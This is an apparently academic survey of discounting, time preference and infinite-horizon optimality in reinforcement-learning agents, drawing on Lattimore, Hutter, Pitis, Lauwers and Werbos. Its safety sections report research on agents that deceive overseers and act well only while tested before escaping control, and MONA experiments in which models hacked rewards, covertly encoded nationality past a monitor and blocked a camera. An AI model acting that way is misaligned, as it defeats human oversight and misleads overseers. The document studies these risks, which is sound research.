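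Weights of 1/t² for season t are also consistent, and they make the agent more patient as it ages. In season 10, about half of its remaining weight falls before season 20, while in season 100 about half falls before season 200. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) credits Hutter and Lattimore with observing that a consistent discount with a growing horizon is an effective choice. But results proved for constant discounting do not always carry over. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its theorems only to weights that shrink faster than a geometric sequence, and 1/t² shrinks more slowly.

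### The cost of inconsistency

An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead is inconsistent, because its horizon moves forward with each step. Lattimore and Hutter give an example equivalent to selling a stand of timber, which can be sold only once. It sells for 1/2 in the first season, 2/3 in the second, 3/4 in the third and so on. If the agent cares equally about this season and the next, and not at all about later ones, it prefers 2/3 next season to 1/2 now, so it waits. In the second season it prefers 3/4 to 2/3 and waits again, and because this repeats every season, it never sells and earns nothing. An agent with γ = 0.9 values a sale in the first four seasons at 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583, so it sells in the third.

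Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have the same kind of window. Lattimore and Hutter say that serious problems seem rare in practice, presumably because few strategic games reward waiting in this way. They also prove that the loss from changing plans, judged by the agent's original weights, is small if the weights change little from one step to the next. Rounding errors and a long enough window therefore cause little loss. With γ = 0.9, the weights beyond the first 100 steps add up to less than 0.0003.

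An agent that knows its weights will change can plan around its own later choices as if other players in a game were making them. In another of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, the agent can secure an outcome worth 8 by its present weights or continue towards one worth 9. If it continues, its weights will have changed by the next step and it will choose an outcome worth only 5 by its present weights, so it does best to take the 8. This kind of reasoning does not always lead to a unique plan, which Lattimore and Hutter count as another reason to use consistent weights.

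### Discounts that depend on the state

Strotz's result does not rule out a discount that depends on where the agent is. Such a discount need not cause preference reversals, because it does not depend on when the agent evaluates its options.

Pitis describes an agent that walks forever along a cliff, on a high, middle or low path. The agent can jump down a level but cannot climb back. Pitis values staying on the high path at 50, the middle path at 0 and the low path at 100, and also assigns values to routes with jumps. No fixed γ below 1 fits all of these values. At γ = 0.9, the values of the routes with jumps imply that staying on the high path is worth −30 and staying on the middle path −20, which reverses their order.

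The following example reproduces the problem. Suppose that heading down from the high path is worth 70 if the agent leaves at once and 60 if it first takes one more step along it. At γ = 0.9, the reward for that step is 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, so staying on the path for ever is worth −3/(1 − 0.9) = −30. If the corresponding values for the middle path are 80 and 70, the reward per step is −2 and staying for ever is worth −20.

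Using a separate discount for each path makes all the values fit. On the high path, suppose each step has a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5. Taking one more step before leaving is then worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, and staying for ever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50. On the middle path, with a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875, one more step before leaving is worth 70 and staying for ever is worth 0.

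Pitis derives this kind of discount from seven axioms. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in a slightly different form. Another requires indifference between policies that lead to identical behaviour, and another requires the agent's preferences among future plans to be the same before and after it acts. The last requires the distant future to matter less and less. Together they imply

U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′)]

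where R is the reward, Γ is a discount that depends on the state and the action, and E[U(s′)] is the expected utility from the next state onward.

Γ can exceed 1 for some steps, as long as future rewards are still discounted over the long run. Earlier theorists had ruled this out by requiring every conceivable sequence of steps to have a bounded utility. Pitis objects that many conceivable sequences are impossible, such as a chess player making the same pawn move over and over, so there is no reason to require preferences about them.

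A designer who prefers a fixed γ can still get the right optimal policy, since Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, some reward function makes the same policy optimal and gives it the same value. But calculating that reward function requires knowing the optimal utilities, so the designer must already have solved the problem. The function may also rank suboptimal policies wrongly, as the cliff example shows, which matters for any agent that never finds the optimal one. Research on more flexible discounts continues. *AdaGamma* (2026) addresses state-dependent discounts, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) combines general discounting with sensitivity to risk.

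### Aims with different time preferences

An agent may serve several aims, each with a sensible constant discount, and still behave inconsistently. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows this with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals:

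- Play for ever: 1.00
- Work for ever: 3.00
- Play for one day, then work: 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20
- Play for two days, then work: 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.18

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. The next day, the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. It keeps playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that, in general, no Markov reward with a single discount can avoid the problem. Suppose a household robot serves Alice and Bob, and is indifferent between two plans whenever they both are. The economist John Harsanyi showed that this condition, together with the standard axioms for gambles, implies that the robot's value function is a weighted sum of theirs. If Alice considers two plans equally good and Bob does not, the robot's preference between them comes entirely from Bob, so it must shrink with delay at Bob's rate.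 By the same reasoning, the robot's preference between plans that only Alice cares about must shrink at Alice's rate. A single discount can meet both requirements only if Alice and Bob have the same discount factor.

Giving the agent some memory solves this problem. At each step, the agent multiplies the weight of each aim by that aim's own discount factor. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while another day of play followed by work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. This reward is not Markov in the original state, but adding each aim's current weight to the state makes it Markov.

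The patient aim now dominates, and after ten days the weight of play relative to work has fallen to about 0.003. If the aims belong to successive generations of owners, the first generation's time preferences bind all the others. To soften this, Pitis accepts some inconsistency and has the agent mix its inherited weights with fresh ones at each step. In a version where the agent gradually comes to value occasional play, following the original plan forever is worth 3.200 to the first decision-maker, and ignoring the past is worth 2.635. If the inherited weights make up 0.9 of the mixture, the agent plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. This is worth 3.105 to the first decision-maker, so including later preferences reduces the value to them only slightly in this example.

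### Long horizons as a danger

An agent that plans further ahead can also plan for things its designers do not want. People who can correct an agent or switch it off can cut off its future rewards. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that this gives long-term planning agents in general, not only those trained by reinforcement learning, an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control. They also argue that testing is unlikely to reveal this tendency in sufficiently capable agents. They therefore propose that governments ban developers from building such agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

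Discounting helps show why the horizon matters for testing. Suppose an agent could gain by escaping control, but would be caught if it tried during a 100-step test. Waiting until the test ends preserves 90 per cent of the gain at γ = 0.999, but less than 0.01 per cent at γ = 0.9. An agent with the higher γ therefore loses little by behaving well under observation, provided it can tell when the test will end.

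The proposal's weakest point is how regulators would identify the forbidden agents. If tests cannot reveal them, regulators need another sign, such as the resources used to build them. *Position* (2025) also treats existential risk from AI agents as serious, but argues that the scale of computation is a poor guide when an agent's ability comes from computation at the time of use. It proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. The paper does not reply directly to Cohen and colleagues or challenge their argument about incentives. But if it is right, controls on resources could miss some dangerous agents and burden some harmless ones. A ban would also give up the benefits of capable agents with long-term goals.

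### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep some of those benefits while training the agent on a short horizon. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Its target is multi-step *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want. An ordinary agent chooses its action to maximise the present reward plus the expected later rewards. A MONA agent maximises

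r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how much the action improves future prospects. The approval takes the place of γV(s′) in the Bellman equation, so the agent's foresight comes from the overseer instead of from its own experience of later rewards. In the orchard, stripping the trees pays 2 more than tending them this season. The MONA agent tends them only if the overseer's approval favours tending by more than 2.

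The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Otherwise the agent could again learn to produce outcomes that look good for reasons the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under this design, the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action. It can still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action.

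MONA's developers tested it on three tasks. In the first, a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests and then poor code. The model trained with MONA received a lower measured reward but wrote code that did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

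In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its summary alone. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and a monitor missed this. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance did not change, and it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

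The third task was a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent should push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera and push in two. Ordinary training led it to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the released data from the trials with neural networks. In those trials, the ordinarily trained agent hacked the reward in 91.5 per cent of cases. The MONA agent never did, and it behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent of cases.

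A model trained one step at a time can still act on long-term plans, just as language models trained to predict the next word write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that a model might learn to optimise for distant goals internally even if its training does not reward it. MONA also does not prevent hacks that need only one step, such as writing code that lists the expected test answers. The approval must also stay independent of outcomes. When the researchers based it on the decisions of a frozen copy of the loan model, the agent again learned to covertly encode nationality in its summaries.

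A longer horizon does not always bring more danger or more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a case in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the second step makes a bad route look attractive. A short-sighted agent can also happen to carry out the first part of a long hack if that part is highly rewarded by itself. They consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for such hacks.

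### What a short horizon costs

The performance lost under MONA depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the MONA agent is optimal if the approval equals the true optimal value of what follows, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the value of following the expert's policy. But training does not push the agent toward a good strategy whose merit the overseer cannot see. Their example is Move 37, which MONA would probably not have found. The Go program AlphaGo played it in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, and it looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

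In the grid world, the researchers varied both the horizon and the quality of the approval. With perfect approval, a one-step agent did the task properly, but agents with much longer horizons blocked the camera. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without hacking at some horizon. But a designer can only tune the horizon this way if they can recognise the hack, and MONA is most useful for hacks that nobody can recognise.

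These experiments give little evidence of how much performance MONA would lose on long real tasks. The two language-model tasks had only two steps each. In the grid world, the approval came from the value function of a policy that already did the task correctly, and an overseer would not have such a policy for an unsolved problem. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended studying it for more capable ones.

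Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned overseer, which is closer to what a practical system would use. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of cases. Heath attributes the poor result mainly to insufficient training, since that run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The run therefore does not show how much a learned overseer would reduce performance after full training, or whether the agent would start hacking the reward as it became more capable.

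## Adding up an endless future without discounting

Some owners will object to discounting altogether. The economist Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that only a weak imagination makes people count later enjoyments for less. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014) reports that Ramsey nevertheless used a discount rate in some of his calculations, because without one the total could be infinite on many different paths.

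The orchard example has the same problem. Suppose the agent can also leave the trees idle for a season, which gives a reward of 0 and does them no harm. With γ = 1, tending the trees every season gives a total reward of 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. The total is also infinite if the agent leaves the trees idle for a million seasons and then tends them for ever, or if it tends them every other season. The Bellman equation for constant tending, V = 1 + γV, becomes V = 1 + V, which has no finite solution.

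### Average reward

One remedy is to divide the total by the number of steps and see where the result settles:

g = lim (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n as n grows

Tending forever then scores 1, tending every other season scores 1/2, and stripping the trees scores 0. But no finite stretch of seasons affects the score. An agent that wastes the first million seasons and tends from then on has an average of (n − 1,000,000)/n after n seasons. This approaches 1 as n grows, so the agent scores the same as one that tends from the start. Tending for a million seasons and then stripping scores 0, the same as stripping immediately.

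An agent that maximises average reward therefore has no reason to start work this season rather than next season. If it delays every season, its average reward is 0.

The average may also never settle. If the orchard bears fruit for one season, rests for two, bears for four, rests for eight and so on, the running average keeps swinging between about 2/3 and 1/3.

### Blackwell optimality

Under the mathematician David Blackwell's criterion, which keeps the discount factor γ, a policy is *Blackwell optimal* if there is some threshold below 1 such that the policy is optimal at every γ between that threshold and 1. In the orchard, tending for ever is optimal at every γ above 2/3, so it is Blackwell optimal.

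This criterion does count the wasted seasons. Tending from the start is worth 1/(1 − γ), and starting a million seasons late is worth γ¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰/(1 − γ), which is less at every γ. As γ approaches 1, the difference approaches 1,000,000, the number of lost harvests. A Blackwell-optimal policy also has the best average reward, but the converse does not always hold, as *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes. *Bias optimality* lies between these two criteria. It compares the policies with the best average reward by the total amount their rewards exceed or fall short of that average.

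If the environment has finitely many states and actions, a Blackwell-optimal policy exists. For any two policies that each choose a fixed action in every state, the difference between their values is a ratio of polynomials in γ, so it can change sign only finitely often. Therefore, for all γ close enough to 1, either one policy has the higher value or the two are equal. Since there are only finitely many such policies, at least one has a value no lower than any other's for all γ close enough to 1.

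A designer can find this policy with ordinary discounted methods if γ is high enough. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) defines the *Blackwell discount factor*, above which every policy that is optimal under discounting is also Blackwell optimal. The definition covers every optimal policy because an algorithm could return any of them. At γ = 2/3, for example, tending and stripping are equally good, so an algorithm might return stripping, even though tending is optimal there and at every higher γ.

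How high γ must be depends on the environment. If stripping paid 3,000,000 instead of 3, tending would be worth more only if 1 − γ were below one in three million. A designer who doesn't know the environment can't know the threshold, and setting γ extremely close to 1 to be safe can lose the difference between two choices to rounding. At γ = 1 − 10⁻⁸, tending from the start is worth 100,000,000 and starting one season late is worth 99,999,999, but a computer that keeps seven significant digits rounds both to the same number. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) therefore recommends a γ above the threshold but not too close to 1.

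In an example from *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the average reward is 7, so at γ = 0.99 the value of every state includes the same 700. The differences used to choose between actions are small by comparison, and the paper proposes learning nearly Blackwell-optimal policies by adjusting for the average reward.

### Overtaking

The *overtaking criterion* uses no discount factor. It compares the running totals of two reward streams and ranks the first higher if, from some season on, its total stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. It therefore ranks tending from the start above starting late, because tending from the start is ahead by 1,000,000 at every date after the millionth season.

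Some pairs remain unranked, such as an orchard A that bears in odd seasons and an orchard B that bears in even ones. A's lead in total harvest alternates between 1 and 0, so it never stays above a fixed positive amount. Comparing discounted values puts A ahead at every γ, but only because its harvests come one season earlier. Lauwers describes this kind of preference as a form of impatience.

Calling A and B equally good avoids the impatience but has a cost of its own. Suppose that swapping two seasons never matters either. The following streams are then all equally good:

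- A = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)
- A with its first two seasons swapped = (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)
- B = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)

The last two both start with 0. *Stationarity* requires that removing a shared first season leaves the ranking unchanged, which keeps an agent's preferences the same as time passes. Removing the 0 leaves (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …), which is A. So (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) is as good as A, and therefore as good as B. But (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) is B with an extra harvest in the first season. A ranking that places A and B equally must therefore either give that harvest no weight or violate stationarity.

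### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Economists have looked for a rule that ranks every pair of streams. Their streams usually list the utilities of successive generations, but Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, points out that the same mathematics applies to the payoffs of a perfectly patient agent. The main conditions are as follows:

- *Completeness*: the rule ranks any two streams, or counts them as equally good. The theorems also assume that rankings are transitive.
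- *Anonymity*: swapping the utilities of two seasons makes a stream neither better nor worse.
- *Strong Pareto*: a stream is better than another if it is higher in at least one season and lower in none.
- *Weak Pareto*: a stream is better than another if it is higher in every season.
- *Continuity*: a small enough change to the utilities, however many seasons it affects, cannot reverse a strict preference.

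Tjalling Koopmans combined completeness and continuity with four other conditions in work published in 1960 and 1972. The ranking must be stationary, must respond to changes in the first season, and must never put a stream below another that is no higher in any season. Preferences about some seasons must also not depend on what happens in the others. He proved that every such ranking of bounded streams comes from a discounted sum

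(1 − α)(u(x₁) + αu(x₂) + α²u(x₃) + …)

where α lies strictly between 0 and 1 and plays the part of γ. None of the conditions mentions impatience, but together they rule out equal weights. The weakest is the last, since a good harvest may matter more after a bad one. Lauwers calls it unrealistic and treats it as a device to simplify the analysis.

Peter Diamond proved in 1965, without that condition, that if utilities can take any value from 0 to 1, no complete ranking of utility streams satisfies continuity, strong Pareto and anonymity together. Continuity is the debatable requirement, because it depends on how one measures the distance between streams, and some measures make every ranking continuous.

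Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, also dropped the continuity assumption. They proved that no function assigning a number to each stream satisfies both anonymity and strong Pareto, even if there are only two utility levels. This result bears more directly on a designer than the others do, because a utility function assigns a number to each stream.

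This is because the function would need more room than the number line has. We can list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and assign them to the seasons in order, one per season. For any real number z between 0 and 1, let S(z) be the stream with a harvest in exactly those seasons whose fraction is below z, and let S⁺(z) be the same stream with one extra harvest. By strong Pareto, the function must give S⁺(z) a higher number than S(z), which leaves a gap between them.

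If z′ is a larger real number than z, the stream S(z′) has all the harvests of S(z) and infinitely many more. Swapping at most two of its seasons gives it the extra harvest of S⁺(z) as well, and it still has harvests that S⁺(z) lacks. Its number must therefore be higher than that of S⁺(z), so the gap for z′ lies above the gap for z. Every real number between 0 and 1 therefore has its own separate gap, and every gap contains a fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so the function cannot exist.

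Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) show in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* that no function can give a higher number to the preferred stream in every pair that the overtaking criterion ranks.

A complete ranking does not have to come from numbers, and in 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that some complete ranking satisfies both anonymity and strong Pareto. His proof relies on the *axiom of choice*, which says that one can pick an element from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for picking. Zame shows that this reliance is unavoidable when utilities can take any value from 0 to 1, even if the ranking only has to satisfy anonymity and weak Pareto. The existence of such a ranking cannot be proved or disproved from the usual axioms of set theory with a weaker choice axiom, which suffice for almost all of economics. Even with the full axiom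 of choice, nobody can define a specific ranking and prove that it meets the conditions.

*Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers, 2009) reaches a similar result with only two utility levels. There are anonymous rankings that register every improvement in infinitely many seasons and rank every pair of utility streams, but none of them has an explicit description.

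Zame also claimed that any anonymous ranking leaves almost all pairs without a strict preference. In a correction also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample that strictly ranks almost all pairs. They confirm that Zame's other theorems stand.

### Asking for less

Some functions become possible if they don't have to reflect every single harvest. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) recounts that when utilities are whole numbers from 1 up, the lowest utility in a stream is a function that satisfies anonymity and weak Pareto. If utilities can take every value from 0 to 1, no function satisfies both. The lowest-utility approach fails, for example, because harvests of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on beat a barren orchard in every season, but both streams have a greatest lower bound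 of 0.

In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) slightly strengthen weak Pareto by requiring the function to prefer a stream that is higher in all but finitely many seasons and lower in none. They prove that an anonymous function of this kind exists if and only if the possible utilities contain no set of levels ordered like the integers, with neither a lowest nor a highest member. Any finite set of reward levels meets this condition, so the condition is no obstacle for a digital agent.

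When utilities are whole numbers with a lowest level, their function first compares how many seasons each stream spends at that level, and fewer is better. If the counts are equal and finite, it compares the next level up, and so on. This rule is stationary, and it ranks the agent that wastes a million seasons below the one that tends from the start. However, all streams with infinitely many seasons at the lowest level receive the same number, so tending every other season counts as no better than leaving the orchard idle for ever. Average reward does rank tending every other season higher.

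### When no policy is best

The theorems concern rules that must rank every conceivable stream, but an agent only needs to find the best stream its environment allows. Blackwell optimality can identify such a stream in a finite environment, but can fail to when there are infinitely many possibilities.

Lauwers gives the example of a growing forest. People can cut it sparingly for n generations, with a utility of 0.1 each, and then at full capacity for another n generations, with a utility of 1 each. After that the forest is gone and utility is 0 for ever. Alternatively, every generation can cut at a sustainable rate and receive 0.25. Multiplied by 1 − γ to put it on the same scale, the discounted value of the felling plan is

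0.1 + 0.9q − q², where q = γⁿ

This reaches 0.3025 when q = 0.45, which beats 0.25. The best plan has n = 79 at γ = 0.99 and n = 798 at γ = 0.999. However close γ is to 1, the agent still plans to destroy the forest, but it plans to do so later as γ rises. Any fixed felling plan is worse than sustainable cutting once γ is high enough, so none is Blackwell optimal. The average-reward and overtaking criteria both favour sustainable cutting. Making a discounting agent more patient therefore does not always bring its choice closer to that of an agent that does not discount.

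Wyeth and Hutter give a case in which undiscounted utility itself has no best policy. At each step the agent can act or wait. The first time it acts, at step t, it receives 1 − 1/t, and it receives nothing at any other time. It receives 0.5 for acting first at step 2, 0.99 at step 100, and slightly more at step 101. Waiting one more step before acting is always better, but the agent should act at some point because waiting forever gives it 0.

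This resembles the case of the short-sighted agent that never sold its timber, but the period that agent cared about kept moving. Here the agent considers the entire future and has fixed preferences, yet there is still no best plan.

The problem is a lack of continuity, in a different sense from Diamond's. Wyeth and Hutter call a utility function *continuous* if, as more of a history becomes fixed, the highest and lowest utilities still possible converge to the utility of the complete history. In the waiting example, they never do. After a million steps of waiting, the agent could still get almost 1 by acting soon or 0 by never acting. With discounted rewards between 0 and 1, however, everything after step n can change the total by at most γⁿ/(1 − γ), which approaches zero as n grows.

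An optimal policy exists if utility is continuous and the agent has finitely many actions and possible observations at each step. Any sequence of ever-better policies then has a subsequence whose members agree for more and more initial steps and so approach a limiting policy. Because utility is continuous, the values of these policies approach the value of the limiting policy. Continuity fails in the waiting example, where the policies "act at step 2", "act at step 3" and so on approach "never act". The later policies have values near 1, but "never act" has value 0.

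The continuity condition is sufficient but not necessary for an optimal policy to exist. The goal "never let the trees die" is not continuous, since the trees can still die after any number of good seasons. But an agent that can keep them alive has an optimal policy. Average reward isn't continuous either, because the beginning of an endless history contributes nothing to its average.

Continuity also conflicts with anonymity, the requirement to treat all seasons equally. If there are finitely many utility levels, a continuous function must give very late seasons almost no influence. Under anonymity, a harvest in season one matters no more than a harvest in any later season, however late, so it cannot matter at all, and the same holds for every other season. A function that is both continuous and anonymous therefore gives all streams the same number.

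### AIXI with a general utility function

Wyeth and Hutter use continuity to extend AIXI beyond rewards. The agent keeps its usual beliefs, which give simpler hypotheses more weight. The designer supplies a continuous utility function u, defined on both endless and finite histories. The agent follows a policy with the highest expected u, which exists by the argument above.

Hypotheses that predict only the beginning of a history complicate the calculation. For example, an agent's goal might be to have trees standing in season fifty, with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure. One hypothesis assigns probability 0.7 to standing trees, 0.1 to dead ones, and the remaining 0.2 to a history whose predictions stop in season twelve. If stopping represents the agent's death and the designer assigns the unfinished history a utility of 0.5, expected utility is 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8.

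If stopping means only that the hypothesis makes no further predictions, the missing 0.2 of probability could belong to either outcome, so expected utility could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. Wyeth and Hutter examine the *Choquet integral*, a rule that assigns the missing probability to whichever continuations have the lowest utility. Here it gives the worst case, 0.7.

For discounted rewards that are never negative and can be 0, the two readings agree, because the worst continuation gives zero reward, as death does. Otherwise they can disagree. In the earlier gamble between a safe reward of 1 and a risky reward of 2, always taking the risk was worth 2/3 on the death reading, compared with 1 for playing safe. On the worst-case reading, every later step still gives a reward of at least 1, so always taking the risk is worth 4/3 and becomes the better policy.

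Reading the gap as death can also make an agent seek its own end if all its rewards are negative, because a history that stops is then better than one that continues. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing predictions tend to coincide with a chance of death. The worst-case reading also has a computational advantage. A program that approximates a continuous u from below can be used to approximate the expected value of u from below, which is not generally possible on the death reading. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

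### Practical compromises

Bounding the utility function rules out infinite totals, but it doesn't guarantee a best policy. In the waiting example, utility never exceeds 1.

A finite lifetime guarantees an optimal policy, because a finite number of steps, actions and observations allows only finitely many policies. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives AIXI a large but finite lifetime m, mainly because the limit as m grows might not exist. In the waiting example, an agent with lifetime m acts at its last step and receives 1 − 1/m. But if the agent plans for 100 steps and someone switches it off after 60, it receives nothing.

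Discounting makes the same agent act sooner. At γ = 0.999, the best time to act is step 32, for a reward of about 0.97. Koopmans favoured treating generations equally but accepted discounting, since otherwise the present might have to give up a great deal for countless later generations. In his 1975 Nobel lecture, he called the neglect of distant generations "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin." Kenneth Arrow likewise argued that if an investment yields benefits for ever, the undiscounted gain outweighs any finite loss, so the first generation would have to sacrifice almost everything. Lauwers answers that this reasoning assumes conditions never get worse. If decline follows growth, neglecting distant generations could become a serious wrong.

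Discounting also requires choosing a rate, and a small difference in the rate has a large effect over long periods. In figures that Lauwers reproduces, a dollar invested now must return about 16 dollars in year 200 to be worthwhile at a rate of 1.4 per cent, and about 206 dollars at 2.7 per cent. John Ferejohn and Talbot Page suggested in 1978 that principles of fairness between generations could serve as side conditions on discounting. For example, an agent might discount future income but choose only among plans that leave the forest standing.

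Graciela Chichilnisky proposed adding to the discounted sum a second term that depends only on how the stream behaves in the long run. The far future then always counts, but the new term is not continuous, so there may again be no best policy. Suppose the agent can give up one harvest for a lasting improvement to the orchard. The long-run term is the same whenever the agent makes the improvement, as long as it eventually does. If the discounted term favours delay, the agent always gains by postponing the improvement for another season.

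In cases like these, the designer can accept a policy that is only nearly optimal. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, acting at step t comes within 1/t of the upper limit, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows the agent to act at step 100. The designer has to fix the tolerance in advance and make the agent act once it reaches that tolerance. An agent that instead checks at every step whether it would gain more by waiting another step will always wait, and so will never receive anything.

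## Dividing the agent into a utility part and a value part

Once a designer has decided which outcomes count and how much to discount them for delay, the agent still needs a way to choose its actions now. Most designs divide this work between a utility part, which scores outcomes, and a value part, which learns to predict how much of that score is still to come. The agent then uses the prediction to choose actions. The two parts need different knowledge. For example, scoring a living orchard requires a judgement about what is good, while predicting whether today's pruning will lead to one requires experience of how orchards behave.

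The utility and value parts also fail differently. An agent that values a standing orchard at 2, but keeps it and harvests 1 every season, can discover that its estimate was too low. An agent whose utility function scores plastic trees as living ones cannot discover the error from its results, because it judges them all by the same faulty function.

### Werbos's U and J

The engineer Paul Werbos has developed this division since the 1960s, both as a theory of the brain and as a way of building controllers. The user supplies the utility function U and a model with the probability of each result of an action. Solving the Bellman equation then gives J, which corresponds to the optimal value function V∗. With J, the agent can maximise expected U over the whole future by looking one step ahead.

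U has to be a number and not just a ranking, because the agent weighs outcomes by their probabilities. Werbos, in *Using ADP to Understand and Replicate Brain Intelligence*, explains this with food. Most people prefer steak to hamburger and hamburger to nothing, which leaves the size of the gaps open. But someone who prefers a certain hamburger to a coin flip between steak and nothing must place hamburger more than halfway up from nothing to steak. (ADP stands for adaptive dynamic programming, in which a machine learns an approximate solution of the Bellman equation.)

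Werbos also separates utility from what people ordinarily call goals. Most of these goals are tactical subgoals, which people pursue because they lead to better results. An orchard agent might aim to repair a fence before winter even though U gives no credit for fences, because the repair raises J by making later harvests more likely.

Werbos, in *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs*, writes the Bellman equation as

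J(R(t)) = max { U(R(t), u(t)) + ⟨J(R(t+1))⟩/(1 + r) } − U₀

Here R(t) is the agent's estimate of the state at time t, and the lowercase u(t) is its action. The angle brackets denote expected value, and the maximum is over the available actions. The interest rate r replaces the discount factor γ, with γ = 1/(1 + r), so a γ of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of about 11 per cent per step. Pang and Werbos use a slightly different form that divides both U and J by 1 + r. Tending the orchard is then worth 9 instead of 10, and stripping it is worth 2.7 instead of 3. Both values shrink by the same factor, so the agent's choice stays the same.

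The constant U₀, which Ronald Howard introduced, serves endless problems with no discounting, where r = 0. Without it, constant tending has no finite J. Setting U₀ to 1, the average utility per season, gives J = 1 + J − 1, which any J satisfies. J no longer measures a total, but how far one state is ahead of another. Suppose that a neglected orchard needs one season of repair, without a harvest, before it bears normally. Then

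J(neglected) = 0 + J(standing) − 1

so the neglected orchard is worth one harvest less. J therefore registers a loss that average reward misses.

A single constant U₀ does not work for every problem. Suppose stripping the land leaves it barren forever. The equation for barren land is then J = 0 + J − U₀, which requires U₀ = 0, but always tending the land requires U₀ = 1. When Werbos explains how to choose actions with this constant, he sets aside what he calls "crossroads phenomena", which seem to include irreversible choices between futures with different average utility.

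### Replacing the next error with J

Werbos shows what can go wrong without J by describing a fisherman who controls a lake and has to meet a quota. After a small die-off leaves him short, he fishes harder the next month. This shrinks the population further and removes young fish that would have grown, so he has to fish harder still, and eventually all the fish die. He could have met the quota in the long run if he had accepted the first shortfall.

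Many adaptive controllers in engineering follow the fisherman's rule, adjusting themselves to reduce the gap between the target and the result at the next step. Werbos keeps their method of adjustment but replaces the gap with J. His design has three learned networks. The *Model* predicts the next state, the *Critic* estimates that state's J, and the *Action* network chooses what to do. To improve the Action network, the agent calculates how a small change in its action would change the predicted state and, through it, J. It then adjusts the network in the direction that improves J.

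In one variant, the Critic learns how much J would change with each feature of the state, rather than J itself. For the lake, one such quantity is the long-run value of leaving one more fish in the water, which economists call a shadow price. If a fisherman knew this price, he would stop increasing his catch once another fish was worth more in the lake than in the net.

The Critic must also be able to represent J. In the maze experiment, Pang and Werbos found that conventional feedforward networks could not learn J, but a network that repeats its calculation many times before giving an answer could. This makes sense for a maze, where the value of a square depends on the whole route to the exit and not just on the walls nearby. But the experiment tested only whether a network could represent a known J, and an agent in a new environment has no correct values to copy. Pang and Werbos also left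 testing how well their network generalises across many mazes to later work.

In *Values, Goals and Utility in an Engineering-Based Theory of Mammalian Intelligence*, Werbos applies the same division to the brain. A *primary motivational system*, which includes parts of the hypothalamus, supplies U. It responds to variables such as blood sugar and pain, and to some social situations. A critic, which he associates with the limbic system, learns J, the source of acquired hopes, fears and preferences. He thinks better understanding can replace those acquired preferences, but not the basic needs beneath them.

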